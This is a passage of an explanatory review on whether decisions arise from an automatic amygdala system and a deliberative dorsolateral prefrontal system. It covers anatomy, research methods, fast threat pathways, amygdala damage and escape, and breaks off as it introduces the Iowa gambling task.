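# Automatic and deliberative decisions in the brain: the amygdala and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex

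## The two-system hypothesis and the brain regions it names

In dual-system accounts, decisions come from two kinds of process, one automatic and one deliberative, which can favour different choices. An automatic process starts without intention, runs fast and needs little working memory, the short-term store for information in use. A deliberative process compares the expected outcomes of the options, which takes time and working memory. Psychologists first based these accounts on behaviour alone, and in the 2000s neuroscientists proposed brain regions for the two processes. In the simplest version of the proposal, the amygdala, an almond-shaped group of nuclei in each temporal lobe, produces the fast reaction, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, produces the considered choice.

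The two-system hypothesis is appealing because it can explain everyday lapses, but a single system could explain them too. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, describes reading the television listings over breakfast, vowing to watch nothing because serious reading would be far better, and then watching television that evening. A two-system theorist attributes the morning's resolution to the dlPFC and the evening's viewing to the amygdala. But a single valuation that gives extra weight to whatever is immediately available would produce the same reversal. Foxall himself asks whether the story involves two competing agents or one person whose preferences change over time.

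### From fast and slow thinking to brain systems

The idea of two kinds of thinking is ancient. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes it as a prominent research programme since the 1960s, when experiments began to show that people break elementary rules of logic and probability if a problem prompts an appealing wrong answer. One such problem offers a prize for drawing a red marble from either a small tray of ten marbles, one of them red, or a large tray of a hundred, nine of them red. People often pick the large tray, although the chance of winning is 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the small one. The usual explanation is that the number of red marbles comes to mind at once, while comparing the ratios takes effort that most people never make.

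The psychological half of the hypothesis can be tested without brain imaging. If it is right, people who give the supposedly deliberate answer should take longer and do better on tests of cognitive ability. Hurrying people, or making them memorise something at the same time, should make that answer rarer. Early studies of logic, morality and cooperation found all of these effects. Later studies, including some large replications, often did not, and De Neys reads the available meta-analyses as showing a very small effect, if there is one at all. The psychological claim is therefore in dispute, separately from any claim about brain regions.

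Neuroscientists assigned brain regions to the two systems when the psychological theory still looked secure. *Ten Challenges for Decision Neuroscience* reviews influential imaging studies from 2003 to 2006 that described their results in dual-system terms. These studies typically linked the slow system to the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the fast system to the amygdala and the ventral striatum, a reward-related region deep in the forebrain.

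The neuroscientist Antoine Bechara drew the contrast most sharply, in a theory of addiction. *Decision making, impulse control and loss of willpower to resist drugs* (Bechara, 2005) contrasts an impulsive amygdala system, which signals the pain or pleasure of immediate prospects, with a reflective prefrontal system, which signals the pain or pleasure of future ones. Once a person has learned social rules, the reflective system normally controls the impulsive one. But a hyperactive impulsive system can override this control, and drugs can trigger involuntary signals from the amygdala that bias or "hijack" the resources willpower needs. Because both systems signal pain and pleasure, the distinction between immediate and future prospects is different from the one between feeling and cold reasoning, though later writers often treat the two as the same.

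Papers also disagree about where the reflective system is. According to Foxall, Bechara's version depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. In a book chapter from the same year, Bechara, Noël and Crone (2005) called the reflective system "orbitofrontal-dependent", after the neighbouring cortex above the eyes. *Altered dynamics between neural systems sub-serving decisions for unhealthy food*, an fMRI study, includes the vmPFC, the dlPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex in the reflective system. *The amygdala and decision-making* (2011) groups the vmPFC with the amygdala under emotion and the dlPFC with the hippocampus under memory, but still assigns the amygdala to an "impulsive" system.

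A patient with vmPFC damage who keeps making ruinous choices fits Bechara's theory well but provides very little evidence about whether the dlPFC does the deliberating.

### The regions and their connections

The hypothesis includes the dlPFC because of its ties with working memory, rules and planning, and its connections suit that role. *Neuropsychology of prefrontal cortex* lists its main connections as those with the lateral thalamus, the dorsal caudate nucleus, the hippocampus and the rest of the neocortex. The orbital cortex instead connects with the medial thalamus, the hypothalamus, the ventromedial caudate and the amygdala. The vmPFC, which researchers link to the value of options, includes the inner part of this orbital surface and the adjoining lower part of the medial wall, though authors draw its borders differently.

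Two parts of the amygdala do quite different work. The basolateral amygdala (BLA) resembles cortex. Most of its neurons excite their targets, it receives most of the sensory input (some of it straight from the thalamus), and it exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex. The central amygdala (CeA) resembles the striatum. Its neurons are overwhelmingly inhibitory, and it provides the amygdala's main output to the hypothalamus and brainstem centres that drive freezing, startle and bodily arousal. John, Bullock and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction*, describe clusters of inhibitory "intercalated" cells between the two that can hold back the CeA's output or release it. Much of this detail comes from rodents, and human scans often cannot separate the CeA from its neighbours, so human studies tend to report a wider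 "central-medial" region. The CeA best fits the label "automatic", if any part of the amygdala does, and the BLA fits it much less clearly.

The best evidence on how the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex connect comes from tracers, substances that neurons carry along their fibres. Aggleton, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Complementary Patterns of Direct Amygdala and Hippocampal Projections*, injected radioactive amino acids at twelve sites in the amygdalas of nine macaques, waited about a week and mapped where the label ended up. Only injections in two divisions of the basal nucleus, which belongs to the BLA, labelled the prefrontal cortex widely. The label was dense in parts of the medial and orbital cortex and clear in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer surface, but area 46, the core of the dlPFC, had only isolated patches. Injections centred on the lateral, accessory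 basal or central nuclei left no label anywhere on the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex.

Although direct connections between the amygdala and the dlPFC are sparse, *Translation of monosynaptic circuits underlying amygdala fMRI neurofeedback training* reports direct two-way connections in monkeys between the amygdala and a lateral prefrontal region. That region belongs to the salience network, a set of areas that respond together to important events, and it may not be the part of the dlPFC that decision researchers usually mean.

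Most signals between the two regions therefore travel indirectly. In the route that John and colleagues trace, signals pass from the amygdala to the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, then forward through the orbital surface to the lateral areas. In the other direction, the lateral areas reach the orbitofrontal cortex in two or three steps, and its posterior part projects heavily to the intercalated cells that regulate the CeA. Another possible indirect route runs through the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner wall of the frontal lobe. John and colleagues report that it has the strongest links to the rest of the prefrontal cortex, and *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Projections to the Amygdala in Primates* has since mapped its projections to the basal nuclei layer by layer.

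Activity in the two regions can still be closely related. *Prefrontal inhibition of threat processing reduces working memory interference* found strong negative coupling in both directions between the amygdala and the right dlPFC, and inferred an indirect pathway in addition to those it had modelled through the ventrolateral prefrontal and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. So "the dlPFC restrains the amygdala" is shorthand for an influence that acts through several steps. Some of the likely intermediate regions are in the cortex that Bechara calls reflective and other authors call emotional.

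### Competition, correction or one process

People who agree that "the brain has two systems" may have different theories in mind. In parallel competition, both processes evaluate the options at the same time and the stronger signal determines the choice, as in Bechara's account of addiction. In default and correction, the automatic process produces an answer that stands unless deliberation intervenes. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich hold this view, according to Wang's review of their *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, and the marble problem is usually explained this way too. The third possibility is an integrated process, in which many regions contribute to one evaluation. Defenders of this view can accept that some choices feel instant and others laboured, and treat the difference as one of degree.

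The theories part company over what an experimenter should see:

| | Timing | Damage to one region | When impulse and plan disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel competition | Both processes start together; the automatic one tends to finish first | Choices shift towards whatever the intact system favours | Choices slow down, even when impulse wins |
| Default and correction | The automatic answer comes first; a deliberate one follows only sometimes | Without the corrector, more defaults stand; without the source of defaults, there is less to correct | Only people who stop to reconsider slow down |
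| Integrated process | Time depends on how close the options are in value | Damage to either region impairs the same evaluation, so the deficits overlap | A disagreement is a close call, and slows choice whichever way it goes |

Timing is the easiest of these to measure but the least decisive, because a slow answer may mean that somebody deliberated or only that the options were nearly equal. Brain damage gives better evidence for distinguishing two systems from an integrated process. If losing the amygdala changed only quick reactions and losing the dlPFC changed only considered choices, the result would be hard to explain with an integrated process.

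One difficulty for the default-and-correct framework is explaining what determines when deliberation starts, which De Neys calls the switch problem. Many versions of the theory assume that only deliberation can produce a better answer than the quick one, so a conflict between the two answers, the obvious trigger, can't arise until deliberation has already begun. De Neys proposes dropping this assumption and allowing fast processes to produce both answers. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, reply that the framework is still too restrictive with this change.

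Researchers who study learning classify decision processes differently, by how each produces a response. Model-free valuation uses the rewards that followed an action in the past, without predicting the action's consequences. Model-based valuation predicts those consequences and estimates how good they would be. A Pavlovian response is a built-in reaction, such as approach or freezing, to a cue that predicts something good or bad. Habitually switching on the television after dinner would be model-free, and drifting towards the smell of popcorn would be Pavlovian. Both are automatic, but they need not share any machinery, so "the automatic system" may be two or more systems.

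### What the methods can show

Most of the evidence comes from four methods, which do not reach the two regions equally well. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen over seconds as an indirect sign of neural activity, and it covers the whole brain in healthy people. It is too slow to follow the steps of a quick decision, and researchers usually average over many decisions because the signal from any one is small against the noise. It can show that a region was active during a choice but not that the choice needed it. In *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, Murray and Fellows (2021) point out that correlations between regions in a resting brain also cannot separate direct influence from indirect.

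A lesion study examines people or animals with damage to a brain region to infer what that region is needed for. Such studies are the main source of causal evidence about the human amygdala. They have practical weaknesses because strokes and tumours do not follow anatomical borders, damage can cut fibres that only pass through the region, and the rest of the brain may have had years to adapt. They also reveal little about when during a decision the damaged region would have acted.

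In transcranial magnetic stimulation, researchers hold a coil against the scalp and briefly disturb the cortex beneath it. This lets them test whether the dlPFC matters to a choice in healthy volunteers, within a single session. The amygdala lies too deep to be tested this way, and the disturbance may spread to connected regions. *Ten Challenges for Decision Neuroscience* recommends checking that stimulation meant to weaken self-control also worsens performance on a simpler task that needs control but involves no decision. Without this check, a changed choice shows that the region matters but not what it was doing.

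Electrodes inside the skull give the most precise timing, down to milliseconds, and can sometimes record single neurons firing. In people, surgeons usually implant them to locate the source of epileptic seizures, so the patients are few and clinical need determines the placement. Single-cell recordings can reveal differences that a scan could easily average away, such as the separate populations of amygdala neurons for positive and negative value that *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes. But recordings show only correlation. To show that the activity has an effect, researchers have to change it, by stimulating through the electrodes or in some other way.

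Much of the two-system literature depends on reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process took place because a region associated with it was active. None of these methods justifies that conclusion by itself. Luo and Yu (2015) encounter the limits of reverse inference in *Follow the heart or the head?* when they review gambles with unknown odds. Some scans had shown activity in the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex during such gambles, and people chose faster than when they knew the odds, so Luo and Yu infer that unknown odds engage the intuitive system. But a meta-analysis had found more dlPFC activity for unknown odds than for known ones, which by the same reasoning suggests deliberation. Luo and Yu do not resolve this contradiction.

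Activity in a brain region is only limited evidence of a person's state of mind, because regions do more than one job. Suppose the amygdala is active in 80 per cent of tasks that stir emotion and 40 per cent of tasks that do not, and that both kinds of task seem equally likely before the scan. Finding amygdala activity then raises the probability that the task stirs emotion from 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

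### The objection from integration

In *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, Okon-Singer, Hendler and colleagues (2015), including Luiz Pessoa, argue that emotion and cognition do not divide by brain region. The dlPFC, a textbook "cognitive" area, helps regulate emotion and seems to shield working memory from emotional distraction, although they grant that the evidence for this shielding is correlational. The amygdala can assist goal-directed attention, for instance when someone is looking for an angry face. John and colleagues add that prefrontal signals can promote emotional responses as well as suppress them, depending on the task.

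*Ten Challenges for Decision Neuroscience* makes a more mundane but perhaps more damaging objection, that researchers define the two systems too loosely. They have used the "emotional system" to explain the effects of time pressure, anger, pain and temptation, which have little in common. They have called the orbitofrontal cortex cognitive in some studies and emotional in others. The insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex fit neither system. The theory is hard to disprove if researchers can reassign a region after seeing the scan.

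Some of these points weaken the hypothesis less than others. The dlPFC's role in regulating emotion is consistent with it, since the hypothesis gives that region the job of restraining impulses. A defender of two systems can also accept all the connections anatomists have mapped between regions and still claim that each region contributes something of its own, just as the heart and the lungs constantly depend on each other but do different things. Murray and Fellows put interaction at the centre of their review, but still contrast the innate responses linked to the amygdala, which tend to be rigid, with the flexibility that the prefrontal cortex adds.

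A defender who gives that reply must still say what the amygdala contributes, and "fast, rigid reactions" is a doubtful answer. Murray and Fellows review experiments in which monkeys first learn which objects hide which of two foods. The experimenters then let a monkey eat one of the foods until it wants no more, and offer it pairs of objects. Intact monkeys switch to the objects that hide the other food, so their choices must depend on each food's current value to them. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala on both sides largely fail to switch. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage fail in the same way, while damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex has no effect. Losing the amygdala therefore makes the animal less flexible, which should not happen if the amygdala is a purely impulsive system. The comparison leaves out the dlPFC, so the amygdala and the dlPFC may still have separate roles,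 but the amygdala must supply more than reflexes.

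## Escaping an approaching threat

Of the decisions that two-system theorists discuss, fleeing from danger is the best evidence for an automatic response in the amygdala. The evidence starts with experiments in which rats learn to fear a sound. Evidence from people is harder to interpret because researchers still dispute whether a fast signal reaches the human amygdala without passing through the cortex.

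### Two routes to the rat's amygdala

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux worked out how a sound comes to frighten a rat. He used fear conditioning, in which an animal learns that a harmless signal predicts pain. The experimenter plays a tone for several seconds and gives the rat a brief electric shock to the feet as the tone ends. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. Both are Pavlovian responses that the pairings have attached to the tone.

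The sound can reach the amygdala by two routes. Both begin with signals that travel from the ear through the brainstem to the medial geniculate body, the part of the thalamus that handles hearing. On the short route, which LeDoux nicknamed the "low road", fibres run from there straight to the BLA. On the longer route, the "high road", they run to the auditory cortex, which analyses the sound in more detail before signals continue to the BLA. On both routes, the BLA then acts on the CeA, which drives the freezing and the rise in blood pressure.

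LeDoux and his colleagues destroyed one stage at a time to find out which route mattered. Rats without the auditory thalamus, where both routes begin, no longer learned to fear the tone, but rats without the auditory cortex learned normally. Damage to the lateral nucleus, the part of the BLA where the routes meet, also impaired learning. Lizabeth Romanski and LeDoux later found that rats still learned when only the short route was interrupted, but not when both routes were.

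So a rat can learn about a simple tone through the short route alone, but it can also learn without that route. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, report that rodents need the cortex for conditioning that depends on more complex discriminations. The lesion experiments show that the short route can trigger freezing by itself. In a healthy rat, though, both signals arrive within a fraction of a second of each other and either could trigger freezing, so the experiments don't establish which one does.

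Most research on people has concerned vision. The proposed visual short route runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, then to the pulvinar, a large nucleus of the thalamus, and on to the amygdala. Its supporters have used it to explain phobias, and why some people with damage to the visual cortex can guess the emotion on a face they cannot consciously see. Their case depends on three separate claims: the fibres exist, they carry a signal that arrives before the one through the cortex, and this signal determines what a person does.

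### Do the fibres exist?

The strongest anatomical evidence that primates have a pathway from the eye to the amygdala through the superior colliculus and pulvinar comes from macaques. Inagaki, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates*, injected rabies virus into the lateral part of the amygdala in two monkeys. The virus travels backwards along nerve fibres and crosses from neuron to neuron, so its spread traces chains of connections. The researchers waited about two days, which let the virus reach neurons two connections away but not three. They found dense labelling in the pulvinar and much sparser labelling in the superior colliculus, including the upper layers that receive fibres from the eye. Earlier tracer studies had found no direct connection from the colliculus to the amygdala, so the virus had presumably passed through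 the pulvinar. Macaques therefore seem to have the complete pathway, though few neurons in the colliculus may contribute to it.

Human evidence comes from tractography, which reconstructs bundles of fibres from the way water diffuses through brain tissue. The method cannot show which way signals travel, or whether fibres form working connections where they appear to end. Rafal, Koller and colleagues (2015) used it in humans and macaques in *Connectivity between the superior colliculus and the amygdala*. In *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala*, McFadyen, Mattingley and Garrido reconstructed the whole visual route in 622 people and linked it to the recognition of fearful faces. One reviewer, whose comments the journal published with the paper, asked whether the tracts really ended in the pulvinar and where in the amygdala they ended.

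*Mapping the subcortical pathways associated with fear in the human brain* (Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Mengxing and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at connections from many parts of the thalamus to the BLA in 113 people. It compared reconstructions from separate scanning sessions to see which were consistent. The strongest and most robust tracts came from the medial geniculate body, the same relay as in LeDoux's rats, and from the medial and inferior parts of the pulvinar. A tract from the mediodorsal nucleus was also prominent, while tracts from the intralaminar nuclei varied more between sessions. Good agreement between sessions makes a chance error unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an error that the reconstruction method makes every time.

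Some of the same researchers followed the auditory route from an earlier stage in *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear* (Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás et al., 2026). They reconstructed it in 200 young adults, from the auditory midbrain through the thalamus to the BLA. People with denser fibres in this tract were better at hearing words in noise and reported more fear over the past week. The density of a comparison tract, from the thalamus to the auditory cortex, was related to hearing but not to fear. This suggests that the short route is related to emotion, although a questionnaire about the past week can't measure how fast people react.

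The route's importance may also change with age. *Weakening of subcortical and strengthening of cortical visual pathways across early adolescence* describes this shift, using repeated scans from a sample of 4,361 young people. The existence of the fibres in humans is now much more certain than their strength or what they carry.

### Do they carry a faster signal?

Pessoa and Adolphs gathered recordings, mostly from monkeys, which suggest that the cortex responds quickly, so bypassing it may not save time. Neurons in the pulvinar responded 60 to 80 milliseconds (ms) after a picture appeared, which overlaps with response times in the first visual areas of the cortex. Some neurons in the frontal eye fields, near the front of the brain, responded within 40 to 70 ms. Amygdala neurons usually took 100 to 200 ms, and their responses to threatening and neutral faces began to differ only at 120 to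 250 ms. This later time matters more than that of the first response, because an animal cannot react to a threat until its brain has distinguished it from something harmless.

Pessoa and Adolphs concluded that there was no evidence for a working short visual route in primates. They proposed that visual signals spread through the cortex in several overlapping waves, by many paths and shortcuts. On this view, the amygdala and the pulvinar help coordinate the cortex as it evaluates what a picture means for the viewer.

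Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013), in *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, came to a similar conclusion from the speed of recognition. People can begin to move their eyes towards a face or an animal 100 to 120 ms after a picture appears, and they knew of no evidence that people respond faster to emotional pictures. In masking experiments, a second image replaces the first before the viewer can see it clearly. People can judge threat from a face shown this way for 39 ms, but Cauchoix and Crouzet pointed out that this is only how long the brain needs to take in the picture, and that it may need far longer to finish processing it.

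Three years later, Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016), in *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala*, reported much faster responses from electrodes inside the human amygdala. Fearful faces produced a response starting at 74 ms, well before the fear responses in the visual cortex, while neutral and happy faces did not. The early response depended on coarse facial features that remain visible after blurring, which fits the idea of a quick and crude route. Arousing photographs of scenes did not produce this early response. If the amygdala has a fast alarm, it may be specific to certain faces, and a frightened face is a sign of danger nearby rather than an attacker.

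In *Rapid processing of invisible fearful faces in the human amygdala*, Fang and Wang found a response starting at 88 ms to faces hidden by masking. The objection about masking does not apply to their result because they timed the brain's response directly.

The human recordings could not show whether the amygdala passed the early signal on or only received it, because electrodes of this kind pick up the combined activity of many cells, and much of that activity is incoming signals. Inagaki and colleagues therefore recorded the firing of single neurons, which reflects output, in another two monkeys. The monkeys looked at faces with an open mouth (probably a threat), a neutral expression or pouting lips (probably friendly). Between 30 and 80 ms after a face appeared, 10 of 104 amygdala neurons responded differently to the expressions, where chance alone would produce about five.

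A computer classifier that combined the activity of 100 neurons identified the open-mouthed faces well in a window centred on 51 ms. Its overall performance fell to chance at 84 ms, then rose to a higher peak at 163 ms, when it was best at identifying neutral faces. In the temporal cortex of the same monkeys, neurons began to distinguish the expressions at about 70 ms, with no early advantage for threat.

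| Recordings | Amygdala | Visual or temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Older monkey comparison in Cauchoix and Crouzet | 110–200 ms | 90–140 ms |
| Older human recordings in Cauchoix and Crouzet | From about 200 ms | From about 100 ms |
| Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues, humans | From 74 ms, fearful faces only | Later than in the amygdala |
| Inagaki and colleagues, monkeys | About 50 ms | About 70 ms |

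The gap between 50 and 70 ms is less certain than it looks because each time point covers a 50 ms window, so the result at 51 ms includes activity up to 76 ms. Inagaki and colleagues also sampled only the front part of the temporal cortex, and acknowledge that face-sensitive areas elsewhere might contribute. As a more direct test, they suggest blocking activity in the pulvinar to see whether the early response disappears.

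Researchers have also looked for the short route in healthy people, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Garrido, Barnes and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala*, played tones to 12 people who were looking at faces, and fitted two computer models to their brain responses. In one model, sound reached the amygdala only through the auditory cortex. The other added a direct connection from the thalamus. For short stretches of data, ending within 200 ms of the tone, the median probability of the model with both routes was 98 per cent. For longer stretches, it was 70 per cent.

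*Subcortical amygdala pathways enable rapid face processing* (Garvert, Friston and colleagues, 2014) analysed responses to the faces in the same task. Adding a direct connection again improved the model's fit, for stretches of data up to about 180 ms long. Neither analysis found that the direct route was specific to fear. The comparison also depends on which models the researchers include. For faces, the cortical model had a single chain through the primary visual cortex, whereas *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* describes several parallel routes through the cortex. A model with faster cortical routes might have fitted the data just as well.

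fMRI cannot settle the timing, but it can help show what information the route carries. Kragel (2021) identified a functional pathway from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala in two groups, of 56 and 48 people. *Human superior colliculus pathways represent the form and motion of looming objects* (2026) reports that activity in the colliculus reflects both what kind of object is approaching and how it moves. The colliculus may therefore process more than crude outlines, or it may get some of this information from the cortex.

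The newest evidence concerns hearing, the sense for which the animal evidence is strongest. In *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026) played voices to 28 people. Some voices fluctuated rapidly in loudness, as screams do, and others fluctuated slowly. The researchers paired either the male or the female voice with an unpleasant noise to make it threatening. Between 30 and 78 ms after a voice began, scalp electrodes recorded a larger response to the threatening voice, particularly when it fluctuated rapidly.

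A closer analysis made this early response harder to interpret. During conditioning, a brain wave that peaks at around 50 ms was larger for all the rapidly fluctuating voices, including the harmless one. That looks more like general alertness than recognition of a particular threat. The pupil also narrowed early, but the time window for this effect starts at the onset of the sound, before any reaction is possible, so its exact timing means little.

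Cinca-Tomás and colleagues combined tractography with fMRI in a second group. People with a denser tract from the right auditory thalamus to the BLA had a stronger response in the right amygdala to the rapidly fluctuating threat. Neither the left tract nor the tract from the right thalamus to the auditory cortex showed this relationship. The result links the fibres to the amygdala's response to threat, but the evidence about speed came from different people and from scalp electrodes, which cannot easily isolate the amygdala.

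It now seems likely that some faces trigger a fast signal to the amygdala, and possible that some sounds do. It is reasonable to infer from the signal's timing that it avoids the cortex, but none of these experiments confirmed this by blocking the route.

### Does the signal decide behaviour?

The amygdala's early response, at 74 ms, comes too soon for deliberation. Bryan Strange, one of the researchers behind the 2016 recordings, told Medical Xpress that the responses were so fast that they could reflect an automatic or unconscious process (*First direct evidence for ultra-fast responses in human amygdala to fear*, 2016). But speed alone does not show that the early response controls behavior, because the person could still ignore it or act on later information.

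A woman known as S.M. has lost almost all of her amygdala on both sides to Urbach-Wiethe disease, an extremely rare inherited disorder that can leave calcium deposits in the brain. She shows very little fear of outside dangers. When researchers took her to a shop that sold snakes and through a haunted house, she was curious and excited but reported almost no fear. She did panic when she inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide, so she can still feel fear when the trigger is inside her body.

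Pessoa and Adolphs describe two tests in which S.M. was not slow to notice frightened faces. In one, she found fearful faces among distracting pictures at a normal speed. In the other, researchers showed a face to one eye and a flashing pattern to the other, which kept the face out of awareness for a while. Fearful faces reached awareness sooner than happy ones, and the difference was as large for S.M. as for seven healthy people. At least in these tasks, then, detecting a threat quickly does not require the amygdala or the short route to it, so S.M. has apparently lost something that comes after detection.

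Another group of patients shows that the answer depends on which part of the amygdala is damaged. They live in South Africa, where Dutch and German settlers brought Urbach-Wiethe disease in the seventeenth century. The disease is more common there than elsewhere because many people descend from a few founders. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues studied five of these patients in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (2018). Brain scans showed calcium deposits in the BLA on both sides, with no sign of spread to the CeA. The researchers located the deposits by comparing each scan with standard maps of the amygdala's parts, so the exact borders are estimates. An intact CeA might also work differently after losing its main source of input.

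These patients can look like the opposite of S.M. In earlier experiments they were unusually vigilant towards frightened faces and threatening body postures, even when they did not consciously see them. Terburg and colleagues attribute the contrast to the CeA. S.M. has lost it along with the BLA, so new sights and sounds can no longer produce fear through the amygdala. The South African patients still have the CeA, which drives defensive reactions, but lack the BLA, which would normally regulate it.

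The BLA seems to do more than dampen fear, helping an animal learn what is dangerous and respond usefully once it knows. The same South African patients were worse than healthy people at learning to startle more in response to a new signal of danger, which agrees with the importance of the BLA in LeDoux's experiments. These few patients also appear in research on generosity and moral judgement, so any peculiarity of theirs could affect several lines of evidence.

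### How the BLA makes escape possible

Terburg and colleagues designed a task in which freezing would sometimes hinder escape. A picture on a screen warned of a possible electric shock to the wrist. After several seconds the picture might "attack" by growing rapidly, and pressing a button fast enough would prevent the shock. A small picture was a distant threat, which left plenty of time to escape. A medium-sized picture was an imminent threat, and the computer adjusted its speed so that each person escaped about half the time. A picture that filled the screen was inescapable. Similar pictures with a different symbol were safe.

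The main measure was the startle reflex. While people waited for a possible attack, the researchers played short bursts of loud noise and recorded how strongly the muscle below the right eye contracted in a blink. Expecting something unpleasant normally strengthens this blink, but preparing to move quickly reduces that effect. The strength of the blink therefore indicates whether someone is in a passive defensive state or ready to act.

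In 14 healthy people, a distant threat had little effect on the startle blink, an imminent one increased it, and an inescapable one increased it most. When the threat was imminent, the five patients' startle rose significantly more than the healthy group's (p = 0.013), to about the level seen with an inescapable threat. The patients seemed to react to an attack they could escape as if it were inescapable.

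The human experiment did not show that the patients were worse at escaping. The computer adjusted the attacks to each person's speed, so both groups received similar numbers of shocks. The patients took an average of 427 ms to press the button and the healthy people 351 ms, but with only five patients this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The overall pattern across groups and threats was also only modestly significant (p = 0.040). Such a small sample can suggest that a function is important, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

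The patients' extra startle may have come from greater activity in the pons, a part of the brainstem that helps produce the startle reflex. In a version of the task done in an MRI scanner, with a loud scream in place of the shock, the patients had more activity in the pons than 15 healthy people when the threat was imminent. In the healthy people, activity in the pons was more closely linked to activity in the CeA under threat, but this link was weaker in the patients. Although the BLA damage had changed the patients' defensive reaction, the two groups reported about equal fear of the scream, with average ratings of 6.1 and 6.2 on a nine-point scale.

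The evidence about escape itself comes from rats that Terburg and colleagues trained in a box with two compartments. A tone warned of a shock, which the rat could avoid by crossing to the other compartment before the tone ended. A low tone lasted 15 seconds, which gave the rat plenty of time, while a high tone lasted one second. About half the rats became good at escaping after the high tone, and the researchers chose these for the next step. They had used a virus to make neurons in the BLA sensitive to a drug, so they could temporarily silence those neurons by injecting the drug.

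Rats with a silenced BLA could still escape a distant threat, but more slowly. When the threat was imminent, they escaped less often, froze more and startled more strongly. The drug did not have these effects on rats that had not received the virus. The silenced rats had trouble switching from freezing to running when they had to do so quickly. They were not simply more frightened of everything, because silencing the BLA did not increase freezing when escape was impossible.

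The researchers then traced how the BLA normally produces this switch. The medial part of the CeA drives freezing through the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Some neurons in the lateral part of the CeA respond to the hormone oxytocin and can suppress freezing. In rats that had learned to escape well, the connections from the BLA to these neurons had become stronger. When the researchers silenced the BLA but activated the neurons directly with an oxytocin-like drug, the rats escaped imminent threats as often as normal rats did. Blocking the oxytocin receptors in good escapers made them escape less often.

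The rat experiments provide the study's stronger evidence, because the researchers could switch the BLA off and then restore the behaviour by acting on a later part of the circuit. However, the virus often spread slightly beyond the BLA, and all the rats were male. Terburg and colleagues acknowledge that training may have made running to the other compartment a habit. The BLA may therefore enable a learned action without comparing the consequences of running and staying still.

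### How distance changes the response

Freezing can be useful, since a distant predator may overlook an animal that keeps still. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that defence changes in stages. An animal becomes more vigilant where predators might appear, often freezes once it has seen one, and flees or fights when the predator attacks. In one experiment, rats in a box far from a cat froze, or fled if they had a way out, while rats in a box close to the cat panicked and tried to flee or fight.

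Mobbs and colleagues use a formula from ecology to explain what all these responses are for. The probability that a predator kills an animal during some period is

$$P(\text{killed}) = 1 - e^{-\alpha d T}$$

where α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the probability that a meeting is fatal, and T is the time it spends at risk. Suppose it meets a predator once every two hours, one meeting in ten is fatal, and it looks for food for four hours. Then αdT is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, and the risk of death is about 18 per cent. Going home after two hours reduces the risk to about 10 per cent. So does a faster escape that makes each meeting half as deadly. An animal can plan its trips well in advance, but it has to improve its chances in an actual attack within moments.

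Brain imaging in people shows a similar change as danger approaches. Mobbs and colleagues scanned volunteers while a virtual predator chased them through a maze and could give them a painful shock if it caught them. As the predator came closer, activity shifted from the vmPFC to the periaqueductal grey, and the shift was larger when people expected more pain. Song Qi, Mobbs and colleagues later let people decide when to flee from virtual predators that attacked at different speeds. The vmPFC, hippocampus and posterior cingulate cortex were more active with slower attackers, which left more time to decide, while the periaqueductal grey and midcingulate cortex were more active with fast ones.

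These results fit the idea that people rely on different processes depending on how much time they have, but they give less support to the pair of regions in the two-system hypothesis. As the predator approaches, prefrontal activity falls in the vmPFC, which is closely connected to the amygdala, rather than in the dlPFC. The change also looks gradual, as one would expect if several regions contribute in different proportions at each distance.

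With one second to escape, Terburg's rats depended on the BLA to restrain a reflex that the CeA would otherwise have produced. The amygdala therefore contributes both to reacting to a threat and to choosing what to do about it, which further complicates a simple division between an impulsive amygdala and a controlling prefrontal cortex.

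## Choosing between gambles

In the best-known gambling experiment, people who have lost the amygdala gamble worse than other people. The simplest two-system hypothesis predicts that they would gamble better. Someone choosing between two gambles usually has far more time than a rat with one second to escape, so on this hypothesis the dlPFC should mainly determine the choice and the amygdala should mainly cause mistakes.

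### The Iowa gambling task

Bechara and his colleagues at the University of Iowa designed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce the poor decisions that some neurological patients make in everyday life. Clinicians have used a standardised version since 2007 to assess people with any of 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions, according to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

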